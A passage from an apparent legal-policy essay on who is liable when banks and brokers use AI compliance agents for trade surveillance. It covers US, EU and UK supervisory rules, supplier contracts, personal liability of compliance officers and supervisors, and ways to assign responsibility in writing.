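Agents also complicate a defence that large firms rely on in insider dealing cases. A bank's merger department may have inside information about a company while its traders buy that company's shares without knowing it. Under the SEC's Rule 10b5-1, the bank has a defence if it can show that the individual who made the investment decision wasn't aware of the information, and that it had reasonable procedures to keep the information from its traders. A compliance agent that reads both departments' messages crosses that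 barrier. If it tells a trader that an order is on hold because of a pending merger, the trader now has the information. And if another AI agent made the investment decision, it is unclear how the rule's reference to an "individual" applies.

### What American law requires of the firm

Three provisions do most of the work in the United States.

| | Who must comply | What it requires | Does somebody else have to have broken the law? |
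|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 3110 | Brokers | A reasonably designed supervisory system with written procedures | No |
| Exchange Act, section 15(b)(4)(E) | Brokers | Reasonable supervision of people who might break securities law | Yes |
| Advisers Act Rule 206(4)-7 | Registered investment advisers | Written compliance policies, a yearly review and a chief compliance officer | No |

Rule 3110 places "final responsibility for proper supervision" on the broker. FINRA's guidance on chief compliance officers explains that, within the broker, this responsibility belongs to business management rather than to compliance staff. The rule also bars supervisors from supervising their own activities. Their pay cannot be set by the people they supervise, except where the firm's size or the supervisor's seniority makes this unavoidable. The same conflict can arise with an AI agent if the trading desk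 sets the pay of the people who configure it.

FINRA requires a registered principal to review all the firm's securities transactions and keep written evidence of the review, but the firm may use a risk-based system and need not review every trade in detail. An agent could therefore help choose which trades the principal looks at. The principal may delegate part of the review of emails and chats to "persons who need not be registered" but remains responsible for it. Merely opening a message doesn't count as reviewing it, so a principal who clicks through an agent's summaries without reading them is probably not complying.

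The rule doesn't define when an inquiry becomes an investigation. This matters because a broker with an investment banking business must send FINRA a signed report each quarter listing every internal investigation it opened under the rule into possible insider dealing or manipulation. If it concludes that someone broke the law, it must also report that within five business days. An agent may "investigate" 10,000 alerts in a month by searching messages and news, and it would be absurd to list them all, so the firm should write its own definition. A sensible one would start the investigation when the agent or a person finds that a trade may have been illegal, and would require the firm to report it even if the agent then closed the case.

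The Exchange Act provision lets the SEC act against a broker that "failed reasonably to supervise" another person who then broke the law. The firm has a defence if it meets two conditions. It must have had procedures, and a system for applying them, that could reasonably be expected to prevent and detect such a violation "insofar as practicable". It must also have carried out its duties under those procedures without reasonable cause to believe that people weren't following them.

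A firm that tested its agent, rechecked a sample of closed alerts and fixed the errors it found has a good case for this defence even if the agent missed one spoofer. But suppose the weekly test shows that a model update has caused 15 new errors, all in insider dealing cases, and staff don't withdraw the agent's power to close such alerts, although the firm's procedures require it. The firm then has reason to know that its procedures aren't working, and the defence probably fails from that week on.

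The provision covers only the supervision of a person who commits a violation. If an AI trading agent places misleading orders that no human intended, the SEC may struggle to identify such a person. FINRA could still use Rule 3110, which requires an adequate supervisory system whether or not anyone broke the law.

Rule 206(4)-7 applies to investment advisers, including most asset managers. When the SEC adopted the rule in 2003, it explained that inadequate policies are a violation in themselves. An adviser must also carry out its policies, so a firm whose manual requires human review of every serious alert can violate the rule by letting the agent close them. The chief compliance officer must be an "individual", so an AI agent cannot hold the post.

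### FINRA's unfinished guidance

FINRA hasn't written separate rules for AI. In *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024), it told brokers that its existing rules are meant to be "technology neutral" and apply to AI as they do to any other tool, including AI features in software that a firm already buys from a supplier. The notice neither created nor removed any duties. A broker therefore can't excuse a missed violation by blaming an AI agent, but it doesn't face a higher standard for using one.

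Technology-neutral rules still leave room for doubt, because regulators wrote them assuming that people would do the supervising. FINRA's example of AI in surveillance was a tool that summarises possible misconduct for a firm's "(human) compliance personnel", so it gives a broker little guidance on a tool that closes alerts itself. Ruppert conceded in January 2026 that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that "traditional supervisory and governance practices assume".

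In 2024, FINRA wrote that if a firm uses generative AI for supervision, its procedures "should address" the model's reliability and accuracy. By December 2025, FINRA had changed this to "may consider". Neither document is binding, but a firm that ignored accuracy would find it hard to call its system reasonable under either wording.

FINRA's policy agenda of 12 October 2026 includes plans for more specific guidance on how its rules apply to AI tools. FINRA had held a roundtable in September and was still gathering input, and its timetable was "Q4 2026 and following". The oversight report of 7 December doesn't replace that guidance. According to Almazora, the report warns that limited auditability may compound the risks of agents that work with little or no human validation.

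FINRA can explain Rule 3110 in guidance, but to change the rule it has to file with the SEC. The most useful question it could settle in guidance is whether an agent's decision to close an alert can ever count as part of a principal's review and, if so, how much the principal has to check.

The industry has mostly asked for less regulation. Investment Executive's *Hands off AI, SIFMA urges regulators* reports that SIFMA, the main trade association for American brokers and investment banks, wants regulators to apply existing rules to AI rather than write new ones for it. In a letter on modernising workplaces, SIFMA (2025) asked FINRA to drop the parts of Rule 3110 that tie supervision to particular offices, since supervisors now work mainly through central electronic systems. It also asked for guidance on using offshore suppliers and a clearer definition of an "associated person", someone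 whose activities a broker has to supervise.

### Hiring a supplier doesn't transfer the duty

Most firms will buy or rent at least part of their agent, but in the United States this does not change their regulatory duties. ACA Group's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks* states, "Outsourcing does not outsource responsibility." The SEC proposed a detailed outsourcing rule for investment advisers in 2022 but withdrew it in June 2025, so advisers' outsourcing remains subject to their general duties to clients and Rule 206(4)-7.

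The EU has more detailed requirements. Under the rules that accompany MiFID II, its main law on investment services, an investment firm that outsources a critical or important function remains "fully responsible" for its obligations. A function is critical if a defect in it would seriously impair the firm's compliance. The firm must check that the supplier is competent, keep enough expertise to supervise the work, and be able to end the contract without harming its clients. A firm that bought an agent and then dismissed everyone who understands surveillance would therefore risk breaching the expertise requirement, even if the agent worked well.

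Buying a standardised service, such as a price feed, doesn't count as outsourcing a critical function. A supplier could plausibly argue that its ready-made model is in the same category if the model only summarises documents for staff. The argument is weaker for an agent that decides which suspicious orders people see, because the firm must do that work by law.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has added rules on technology suppliers since January 2025. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the firm and its regulator rights to inspect and audit the supplier, set service levels, and provide for a transition period when the contract ends. European regulators can oversee the most important suppliers directly, but that oversight is about keeping services running and secure, so they wouldn't fine a cloud company under DORA because a model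 missed a case of insider dealing.

The UK kept the MiFID outsourcing rules after it left the EU, so firms there also remain fully responsible. It never adopted DORA but has its own regime for suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, and the Treasury decides which companies it covers.

A firm that uses a supplier's language model gains more from the right to test each new version on its own cases before it goes live, and to keep the old version running if the new one fails, than from the right to inspect the supplier's offices. An inspection is of limited use because nothing in the offices would explain why the model closed an alert. Shaw (2026), in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks*, reported that few firms had clear policies on human oversight of AI or on how suppliers should handle cybersecurity.

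### Whether the EU AI Act covers surveillance of traders

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems intended "to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers. A compliance agent that reads a trader's messages and compares their orders with their past habits seems to fit that description. According to the preamble, such systems can affect people's careers, livelihoods and privacy. If an agent wrongly accuses a trader of manipulation, the trader could lose their job and struggle to find another.

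There are two main arguments against this reading. One is that the agent's purpose is to protect the market, which firms must do by law, rather than to assess staff. The other is that the preamble excludes systems provided for by EU law to detect fraud "in the offering of financial services". But a preamble can't create an exemption that the articles lack, and that passage is about services such as loans and insurance. A trader who spoofs isn't obviously committing fraud in offering a service. The Act's list also exempts fraud detection in its entry on credit scoring but not in its entry on workers.

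The Act also exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only prepare material for a human decision. An agent that only gathers records could be exempt. But a listed system that profiles people is never exempt, and profiling in EU law includes automatically evaluating people's behaviour or performance at work. Comparing one trader's cancellations with that trader's own history is probably profiling.

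Whether an agent falls into the category therefore probably depends on what it examines. A check of orders against a fund's 5% limit provides almost no information about the trader and is probably outside the category. Surveillance of clients is also outside it, since clients aren't the firm's workers. Surveillance of the firm's traders, particularly of their messages, probably falls inside it, though a court could disagree.

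If the category applies, the firm must assign trained people to oversee the agent, keep its logs, and tell employees and their representatives before using it. A general notice that the firm monitors trading with AI should be enough, so the firm wouldn't have to warn a suspect. A bank that builds its own agent on a rented model would probably count as the system's provider and have heavier testing and documentation duties. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

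These duties were due to start in August 2026 but now begin on 2 December 2027. They will apply to an agent already in use by then only after its design changes significantly. Few agents will go long without such a change, so a five-year contract signed today should state who will pay for compliance.

### What the firm can recover from the supplier

A firm that has paid for an agent's mistake can try to recover the money under its contract with the supplier, but it first has to show that the supplier broke a promise. Many software contracts promise only that the product will work broadly as its documentation describes, and the documentation may warn that the model can make errors. A useful promise would be measurable. For example, the supplier could promise that the agent will catch at least 45 of 50 planted violations in an agreed test every quarter.

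The firm then has to show that the supplier's failure caused the loss. If the agent scored a spoofing alert at 8 out of 100 and the firm's own code closed everything below 10, the supplier will blame the threshold. If the agent never received the client's messages, the supplier will blame the data feed. The firm needs the logs described earlier as much here as it does with a regulator, so it needs a contractual right to any that the supplier holds.

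Even a successful claim against the supplier may recover little. Suppliers often limit their liability to about a year's fees. If a firm pays $400,000 a year for its agent, and a missed case costs it a $5 million fine and $1 million in legal fees, that limit would leave the firm at least $5.6 million short. Many contracts also exclude regulatory fines.

Courts may refuse to let a firm recover a fine from its software supplier, even when the contract allows it. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal stopped the supermarket chain Safeway from suing former directors and employees over a penalty for price-fixing, because the law had imposed that penalty on the company itself. The case didn't involve a software supplier, but a supplier would probably cite it. Compensation that the firm has paid to clients is easier to recover than a fine.

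The supplier may have rented its model from a larger company on terms that exclude almost all liability. A start-up with $2 million in the bank can't pay a $6 million claim, whatever liability limit it agreed to. For a small firm, the supplier's insurance may therefore matter more than a high limit in the contract.

Neither a fined broker nor an investor who lost money to a manipulator can use the EU's new product liability directive to recover their losses. The directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault, for products sold after 9 December 2026. But it covers only death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. Its preamble excludes purely economic loss, and only human beings can claim. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI in 2025.

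Regulators can sometimes pursue a supplier directly, most easily when it has helped someone break the law. Edge Financial Technologies, a small American software company, built custom trading software for Navinder Sarao, a British trader who pleaded guilty to spoofing. The CFTC sued the company, and in 2020 a US court ordered it to pay for aiding him. A supplier whose agent fails to notice a spoofer is in a very different position because it neither knew of the scheme nor helped with it. FINRA has no authority over a supplier that isn't a member.

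Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee wrote to the SEC's chairman with questions about AI agents that trade for retail customers. Their concerns included "the accountability of AI developers". The letter was about agents that trade or advise, but any answer could also affect suppliers of compliance agents.

### Whether full liability discourages useful tools

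Critics of the present arrangement argue that it punishes firms for trying better tools. The White House's science office gave this general worry some official support in September 2025, when it asked the public which federal rules "unnecessarily hinder" AI adoption (OSTP, 2025).

In surveillance, the worry is most convincing when applied to records. Suppose a broker's old software detects 15 of 20 violations, and staff act on all 15. The broker replaces it with an agent that detects 18 but wrongly closes two of them, so four violations go uninvestigated instead of five. The broker's surveillance has improved, but the broker is now easier to prosecute. The old software left no trace of the five violations it missed, while the agent's log records that the broker had evidence of two and did nothing.

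A cautious firm might respond by refusing to buy the agent or by configuring it to record less. Either would make markets slightly worse. The risk is larger if courts decide that a firm knows whatever its agent has concluded.

One argument for holding the firm liable is that it can do the most about the agent's errors. It chooses the data and thresholds, decides which alerts the agent may close, and employs the people who check the agent's work. If the supplier were liable instead, the firm would have less reason to pay for rechecking closed alerts, and the supplier couldn't recheck them because it can't see the firm's trading. Firms could also escape their duties by buying from a supplier with no money to pay damages.

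Liability can also encourage firms to adopt new tools. In the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case, a US appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried radios. If agents become clearly better than older software, a regulator could similarly argue that surveillance without them is no longer reasonable. The accuracy results so far don't support that argument for language models.

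The case for leaving responsibility with the firm is stronger, mainly because supervision law already excuses reasonable mistakes. The trade association SIFMA's request that regulators keep applying existing rules also supports this, because those rules hold the firm fully responsible.

The arrangement is weakest where the firm has no control over its supplier. Only the supplier can explain what changed in a model update, and a small adviser can't negotiate with a large technology company for notice or testing rights. The EU's DORA solves part of this problem by requiring certain contract terms, but American regulators have no equivalent for brokers and advisers.

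The problem with records is easier to fix. FINRA could explain in its pending guidance that a wrongly closed alert isn't in itself evidence of poor supervision if the firm had tested the agent, rechecked a sample of the alerts it closed and acted on the errors. Firms would remain liable for careless supervision, but a tool's good records would be less of a reason to avoid it.

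## When compliance officers, supervisors and traders are personally liable

The penalties for Knight Capital, Citigroup and JPMorgan described earlier all fell on companies. Regulators can also fine individual employees or ban them from the industry, and UK rules forbid firms to pay their employees' fines. Whether employees are liable depends mostly on what they knew and what they had the power to change. The compliance officer who reads an agent's alerts may therefore face less risk of liability than the manager who decided to use the agent.

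### Traders and their supervisors

Traders are personally liable for their own trades. A trader who buys shares on inside information breaks the law even if a compliance agent approved the order, because the offence depends on what the trader knew. The agent's approval can help a trader who acted in good faith. If a trader asks whether a company is on the restricted list, describes the order accurately and gets the wrong answer, a regulator would struggle to show a deliberate breach. The approval helps much less if the trader forgot to mention that the order was for an option.

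Supervisors can be liable for violations by the people they manage. In the United States, the SEC can charge both firms and individual supervisors with failing to supervise, and both can use the reasonable-procedures defence. An ignored warning is strong evidence against a supervisor, and each alert from an AI agent is a warning that records when it was sent and to whom.

In April 1991, four executives of the investment bank Salomon Brothers learned that the head of its government bond desk had submitted a false bid at a US Treasury auction. They agreed that the bank should tell the authorities, but for months nobody did. Nobody restricted the desk head, who then submitted another false bid. In 1992 the SEC penalised three of the four executives, including the chief executive, for failing to supervise.

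The fourth was the bank's chief legal officer, who didn't manage the trader. The SEC didn't charge him but warned that a lawyer or compliance officer in that position can become a supervisor. The SEC's test is whether the person had enough responsibility, ability or authority to affect the trader's conduct, and it thought the legal officer did once management involved him in the response.

The same reasoning matters for anyone who runs a compliance agent. An officer who can make the agent hold a trader's orders has some ability to affect that trader's conduct, while one who only passes alerts to the head of the desk has much less.

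### Compliance officers in the United States

In March 2022, FINRA set out its own approach for brokers in Regulatory Notice 22-10. At the time, FINRA's head of enforcement, Jessica Hopper, said that compliance officers' work to promote good practice "does not automatically make them supervisors".

Under the notice, a chief compliance officer can be liable under Rule 3110 only if the firm gave that officer supervisory duties. The firm can assign these duties in its written procedures, or a senior manager can assign them informally, for example by asking the officer to review one desk's trades. FINRA must also show that the officer failed to carry out those duties reasonably.

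Even then, FINRA may decide not to charge the officer. It is more likely to bring charges if the officer knew of several warning signs and did nothing, or if the failure harmed customers. It is less likely to if the officer took the problem to the firm's leaders, or if the firm gave the officer too few staff, too many other jobs or confusingly divided duties.

When a firm writes procedures for an agent, it can give a compliance officer supervisory duties without noticing. Procedures that have the chief compliance officer review the agent's alerts and advise the desk describe a compliance job. If the officer instead reviews the alerts and decides which held orders may proceed, the job is probably supervisory, and an officer who signs those procedures takes on more personal risk.

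The notice covers only Rule 3110, and the SEC has its own practice. SEC enforcement directors have said for years that the agency generally charges compliance officers only when they took part in the misconduct, misled regulators, or failed wholesale in their duties. These statements describe how the SEC uses its discretion, so a compliance officer can't rely on them as a legal defence.

The SEC charged a compliance officer at Wells Fargo Advisors over altering the record of a closed review, not over the decision to close it. In 2010 the officer reviewed trades that a broker had made in Burger King shares shortly before a takeover announcement, and closed the review with no findings. After the SEC charged the broker with insider dealing in 2012, the officer added text to the old record that made the review look more thorough. In 2015 an administrative judge found that the officer had altered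 the record but imposed no penalty.

"Wholesale failure" is the hardest of the SEC's three situations to predict, because no rule defines it. In 2015 the chief compliance officer of SFX, a small adviser to athletes and entertainers, paid $25,000 to settle charges after the firm's president had stolen from clients. The SEC found that the officer was responsible for a review of cash flows in client accounts, which the firm's manual required, and hadn't done it. An officer who never runs a weekly test of the compliance agent that the manual requires would likewise be at risk, though one who ran every test and misread a single result would be much safer.

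### The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime

The UK introduced this regime in 2016, when confidence in financial regulation was low after the financial crisis, according to the government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime*. It applied to banks first and has covered most brokers and asset managers since December 2019. The EU has no bloc-wide equivalent, although Ireland adopted a similar regime in 2024.

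Senior managers, such as the chief executive and the head of compliance, are at the top. Each has a statement of responsibilities, which records the parts of the business they answer for. DLA Piper's *FCA and PRA AI Update* explains that regulators also prescribe certain responsibilities, which the firm must allocate among its senior managers.

To penalise a senior manager for a firm's breach, the regulator has to prove that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the activity in which the breach occurred, and that the manager didn't take the steps someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that this covers steps to stop a breach from continuing as well as steps to prevent it. A manager who learns that a check has failed can therefore be liable for what it misses afterwards, even if nobody was to blame for the original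 fault.

The firm itself must certify other staff who could do significant harm in their jobs, and reassess them at least once a year. They include people who approve the use of a trading algorithm, approve a significant change to one, or monitor whether one still meets the firm's obligations. These roles concern algorithms that trade, so whether the person in charge of a compliance agent needs certification depends on what the agent checks. A person who uses an agent to decide whether trading algorithms comply probably needs it, but one whose agent reads human traders' messages may not, unless another ground applies, such as managing certified staff.

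Almost all staff must also follow conduct rules, which require integrity and due skill, care and diligence. These rules apply to compliance officers whether or not they supervise anyone, so a UK officer who carelessly dismisses an alert can be liable where an American one would fall outside Rule 3110. The FCA has to show that the person's conduct was unreasonable in the circumstances, so a simple mistake isn't enough.

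The FCA's *PS26/6* adjusted the regime's certification, statements of responsibilities and other requirements, and most of the changes took effect on 24 April 2026. A bill introduced in May, which was going through Parliament in July, would go further. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reports that the bill would take the certification regime out of statute and repeal detailed requirements for statements of responsibilities. Neither of those changes would remove the reasonable-steps test.

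### What the FCA said about AI in 2026

Throughout 2026 the FCA maintained that AI doesn't change who is responsible. In June it reaffirmed that it had no plans for AI-specific rules, according to Buzzacott's *AI in asset management*. There is also no prescribed responsibility for AI, as Addleshaw Goddard points out, so each firm has to decide which senior manager answers for its agents. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) warns that firms risk enforcement if they can't identify that manager, or if their leaders can't explain how important AI tools operate or are controlled.

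The steps the manager must then take are much less clear. In January, Sheldon Mills of the FCA launched a review of AI in retail finance and asked, in a speech quoted by the software vendor Aveni, what "reasonable steps" would look like when a firm's model updates every week. The next day, Davidson (2026), in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers*, reported lawyers' fears that gaps in the rules could leave senior managers liable for AI failings. The House of Commons Treasury Committee had asked the FCA to explain, by the end of 2026, how much assurance it expects senior managers to have.

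The Mills Review, which reported in July, found the existing framework a strong foundation but expected autonomous systems to put increasing pressure on the senior managers regime, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026). Freeths' *FCA's Mills Review* adds that the review highlighted how complex accountability has become among firms, their managers, suppliers and model developers.

The FCA followed this with two publications, including *AI in financial services* (2026), from 19 October, which gives examples of good and poor practice. Governance and accountability is one of its three main subjects, as LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) explains. In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle complained that the FCA publication does little to clarify what the regulator expects.

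The FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* in November 2026. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that firms and their senior managers remain responsible for a system whether they build it or buy it. Firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates and which controls it needs, both in real time and under stress.

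Much of that document concerns agents that deal with consumers, for example by making payments, so applying it to surveillance takes some interpretation. For a compliance agent, it would be sensible for the senior manager to know which alerts the agent may close, how many planted violations it missed in the last test, and who takes over its alerts if it fails on a volatile day. A manager can know these things without understanding how a language model works.

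### One restricted purchase and five failures

Suppose a bank is advising a chemicals company on a merger and puts the company on its restricted list on Monday. On Wednesday one of the bank's traders, who knows nothing about the merger, buys 20,000 of the company's shares for the bank. The purchase breaks the bank's policy but is probably not insider dealing. Regulators could still penalize the bank, because American brokers must have procedures to prevent the misuse of inside information, even if nobody misuses it.

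The purchase could have reached the market for several reasons, and different people would be responsible for each. No regulator or court appears to have decided whether an individual is liable for a compliance agent's mistake, so the table is analysis based on the general rules.

| What went wrong | Evidence to examine | Whose conduct | Likely standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody loaded the updated restricted list | Transfer logs, list versions, any daily comparison of entries | The manager in charge of the data and the person assigned to check it | US: reasonable supervision, if they had supervisory duties. UK: reasonable steps for a senior manager, due care for other staff |
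| The agent had the list and missed the match | The agent's inputs, model version, test results, earlier errors | Whoever approved the agent for this task and whoever monitored it | US and UK: as above, judged on the test results available at the time |
| The agent escalated and the officer dismissed the alert | The alert as the officer saw it, records opened, workload, written reason | The officer and the manager who set the workload | FINRA: reasonable performance of any supervisory duties. SEC: usually participation, deceit or wholesale failure. UK: due skill, care and diligence |
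| A supervisor overrode the block under pressure from the desk | The override record, calls and messages, the list at that moment, who sets the supervisor's pay | The supervisor and whoever applied the pressure | US: reasonable supervision. UK: due care, and integrity if they knew the purchase was forbidden |
| A supplier's update disabled the check | Update notices, the contract, test results, the first sign of trouble | The manager responsible for the supplier and the person who runs the tests | US: reasonable supervision, if they had supervisory duties. UK: reasonable steps for a senior manager, due care for other staff |

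If nobody loaded the list, liability depends largely on how long the problem lasted and who could have noticed it. A transfer that failed for the first time on Tuesday night is a poor basis for charging anyone. If the bank's software had emailed a warning every morning for three months to an inbox that nobody read, the case would be more like Knight Capital's, which involved 97 emails. The head of compliance would probably be more exposed in the UK than in the United States. In the United States, Rule 3110 may not apply to that person, because keeping the list is usually compliance work, not supervision of traders. In the UK, the head of compliance is normally a senior manager and has to show that they took reasonable steps.

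When the agent misses a match, the officer who never received an alert has done nothing wrong. A regulator would look at the decision to use the agent. If the order named the restricted company, a simple lookup would have caught it, and the person who replaced that lookup with a language model would find the decision hard to defend. The decision is easier to defend if the order was for a little-known subsidiary's bond and the agent had found 48 of 50 such links in tests. In that case, nobody may be personally to blame, although the bank still has to deal with the consequences.

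Whether an officer can be excused for dismissing an alert depends heavily on what the screen showed. Dismissing it is very hard to excuse if the alert quoted Monday's entry on the restricted list beside Wednesday's order. It is much more forgivable if the alert read "possible name match, low confidence" and was the thirtieth of the day. If the agent recommended closing the alert, automation bias may explain why the officer agreed, but the officer could still be criticized for not opening the list when there was time to. If the bank expected 200 reviews a day, its managers would have to explain that number.

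The override is the clearest case for personal liability, because the supervisor was warned, could have stopped the order and chose to release it. If the head of the desk had written, "We're losing money, just release it," that message wouldn't excuse the supervisor, but it would bring the head of the desk into the case too. The supervisor might say they thought the company had come off the list that morning, but checking the list would have shown whether it had. A compliance officer who objected in writing is in a good position even if the supervisor ignored the objection.

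The closest precedent for a supplier's update to a monitoring model is a UK case about a bank's computer systems. In 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new platform run by a sister company, Sabis, and many customers lost access. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised Sabis properly, including getting enough assurance that Sabis was ready. A senior manager who accepts a supplier's word that a new model version is safe, without testing it, runs a similar risk.

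Abarca had months to ask questions. But if a supplier changes the bank's model without notice on Tuesday night and the next weekly test is on Friday, nobody has much chance to prevent Wednesday's purchase. The investigation would then turn to the contract and to whoever agreed that the supplier could make changes without notice. This will matter to many firms. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms rated highly material, up from 35% two years earlier, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

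### Whether reviewers become scapegoats

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how a human operator can take the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. In her account, published in 2019, the operator can protect the system by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

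One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion blamed the pilots. Elish argues that automation also contributed, because it had left pilots with less practice at flying manually and they then had to take over in an emergency.

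A similar criminal case arose in Arizona, where one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018 while its safety driver was looking at a phone. US accident investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber for poor oversight of its drivers and for doing too little about automation complacency. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

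A compliance officer can end up in the same position. Suppose the agent leaves a key message out of its summary and the officer, who has ten minutes for the case, clicks "close". The record names the officer as the person who made the decision, but doesn't mention the people who chose the agent and set the workload. Such situations could be common. DIGIT reports that only around half of the firms that answered the full UK survey said they monitored their AI systems on an ongoing basis, so many reviewers may be relying on systems that nobody else is monitoring.

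Regulators' rules give reviewers some protection from being blamed unfairly for a missed mistake. FINRA treats inadequate staffing and confused duties as reasons not to charge a compliance officer, and the FCA has to show personal fault. Reviewers face a greater risk from their own employers. An American employer can usually dismiss a reviewer without meeting any regulator's standard, and a UK firm may have to mention a breach of the conduct rules in a reference to the person's next employer. It is possible that nobody outside the firm will ever examine whether the reviewer had a fair chance of catching the mistake.

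Executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, suggested in May 2026 that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop, as Alexander (2026) reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*. This view puts more of the responsibility on managers, who can change the system, and less on the person who reviews its output.

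### Whether autonomous software leaves nobody responsible

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias made the more radical argument that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of what learning machines do. Matthias reasoned that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine's actions only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour. The manufacturer or operator of an ordinary machine usually has that control, but a machine that learns as it runs can act on rules that nobody wrote or could foresee. Blaming the manufacturer or operator would then be unfair, and the machine can't take the blame either. Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" and concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept the gap.

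The argument applies only partly to a compliance agent. The supplier trains the agent's language model beforehand, so the model usually doesn't learn while it works. But nobody can predict how it will answer in every case, and that is the part of the argument that matters most here. In the example of the missed match, neither the supplier nor the bank knew that the agent would overlook that bond.

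Managers can't predict each mistake an agent will make, but testing can give them a rough idea of how many to expect. A head of compliance can't foresee which alert a new analyst will get wrong, but is still expected to train the analyst and check their work. If tests show that the agent misses 2 of 50 restricted orders, the manager can decide whether to keep a simpler check as well, and is responsible for that decision even though the individual errors are unpredictable.

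This reply depends on the manager understanding enough to decide. HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports that some people in the industry think it is unduly burdensome to hold senior managers accountable for AI they don't fully understand. The FCA considers understanding a reasonable expectation. I agree if understanding means knowing the agent's powers, error rates and safeguards. But hardly anyone could meet a standard that required managers to explain why a model gave each answer, because current models' own explanations are unreliable.

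If the bank tested the agent well, kept sensible backups and reacted quickly, an unlucky error may be nobody's personal fault. That seems acceptable, since the firm can still compensate a client or fix the system. But people often want to punish somebody after a serious failure, even when nobody deserves it. The philosopher John Danaher called this mismatch a "retribution gap" and warned in 2016 that it could lead to scapegoating. The reviewer whose name is in the log is a convenient scapegoat.

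### Assigning responsibility in writing

The most practical answer to both arguments is to make each decision, before anything goes wrong, the responsibility of someone with the authority to decide it differently. For the restricted purchase, the bank would assign at least five duties: keeping the list current in every system, approving the agent for the task, deciding on its alerts, deciding on overrides, and accepting the supplier's updates.

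Each assignment of responsibility should name one person and a deputy, and specify the system and decisions covered. "Compliance is responsible for the AI" is too vague because it doesn't identify the person or the decision. An assignment for overrides could instead read, "The deputy head of trading risk decides whether a blocked order in a restricted share may proceed, after the restricted-list team has confirmed the company's status. The desk that placed the order may not take part."

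The document must also state what the person can do without asking permission. Someone who answers for the agent's performance needs the power to withdraw the agent's authority to close alerts, and someone who answers for updates needs the power to refuse one. If the person who accepts updates has to install whatever the supplier sends, the assignment creates a moral crumple zone, in which that person takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

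The assignment should also specify the information and resources the person will receive. An alert reviewer, for example, might get access to the original records, no more than 36 alerts in a six-hour shift, and a named manager to tell when the queue grows longer. If the queue reaches 80 and the reviewer reports it, that manager is responsible for deciding what to do. The assignment should state this explicitly so that the reviewer doesn't have to prove it after a violation.

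Clearly assigned duties can increase a person's risk of liability. Under FINRA's notice, poorly defined duties count in a compliance officer's favour, so an officer may prefer to keep them vague. The firm has reason to want them clear, because confused duties make its supervision look unreasonable. It is fair for the officer to accept clearly defined duties in return for the authority and staff to carry them out, and to be able to refuse the duties in writing if those are missing.

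The person should sign and date the assignment before the agent goes live, and the firm should revise it whenever the agent gains a new power, moves to a new market or gets a new supplier. A UK firm also has to keep it consistent with its senior managers' statements of responsibilities. In a small firm, one person may hold all five duties, but the assignment can at least record which checks an outside consultant performs and who decides whether the person holding the duties may trade a restricted share.
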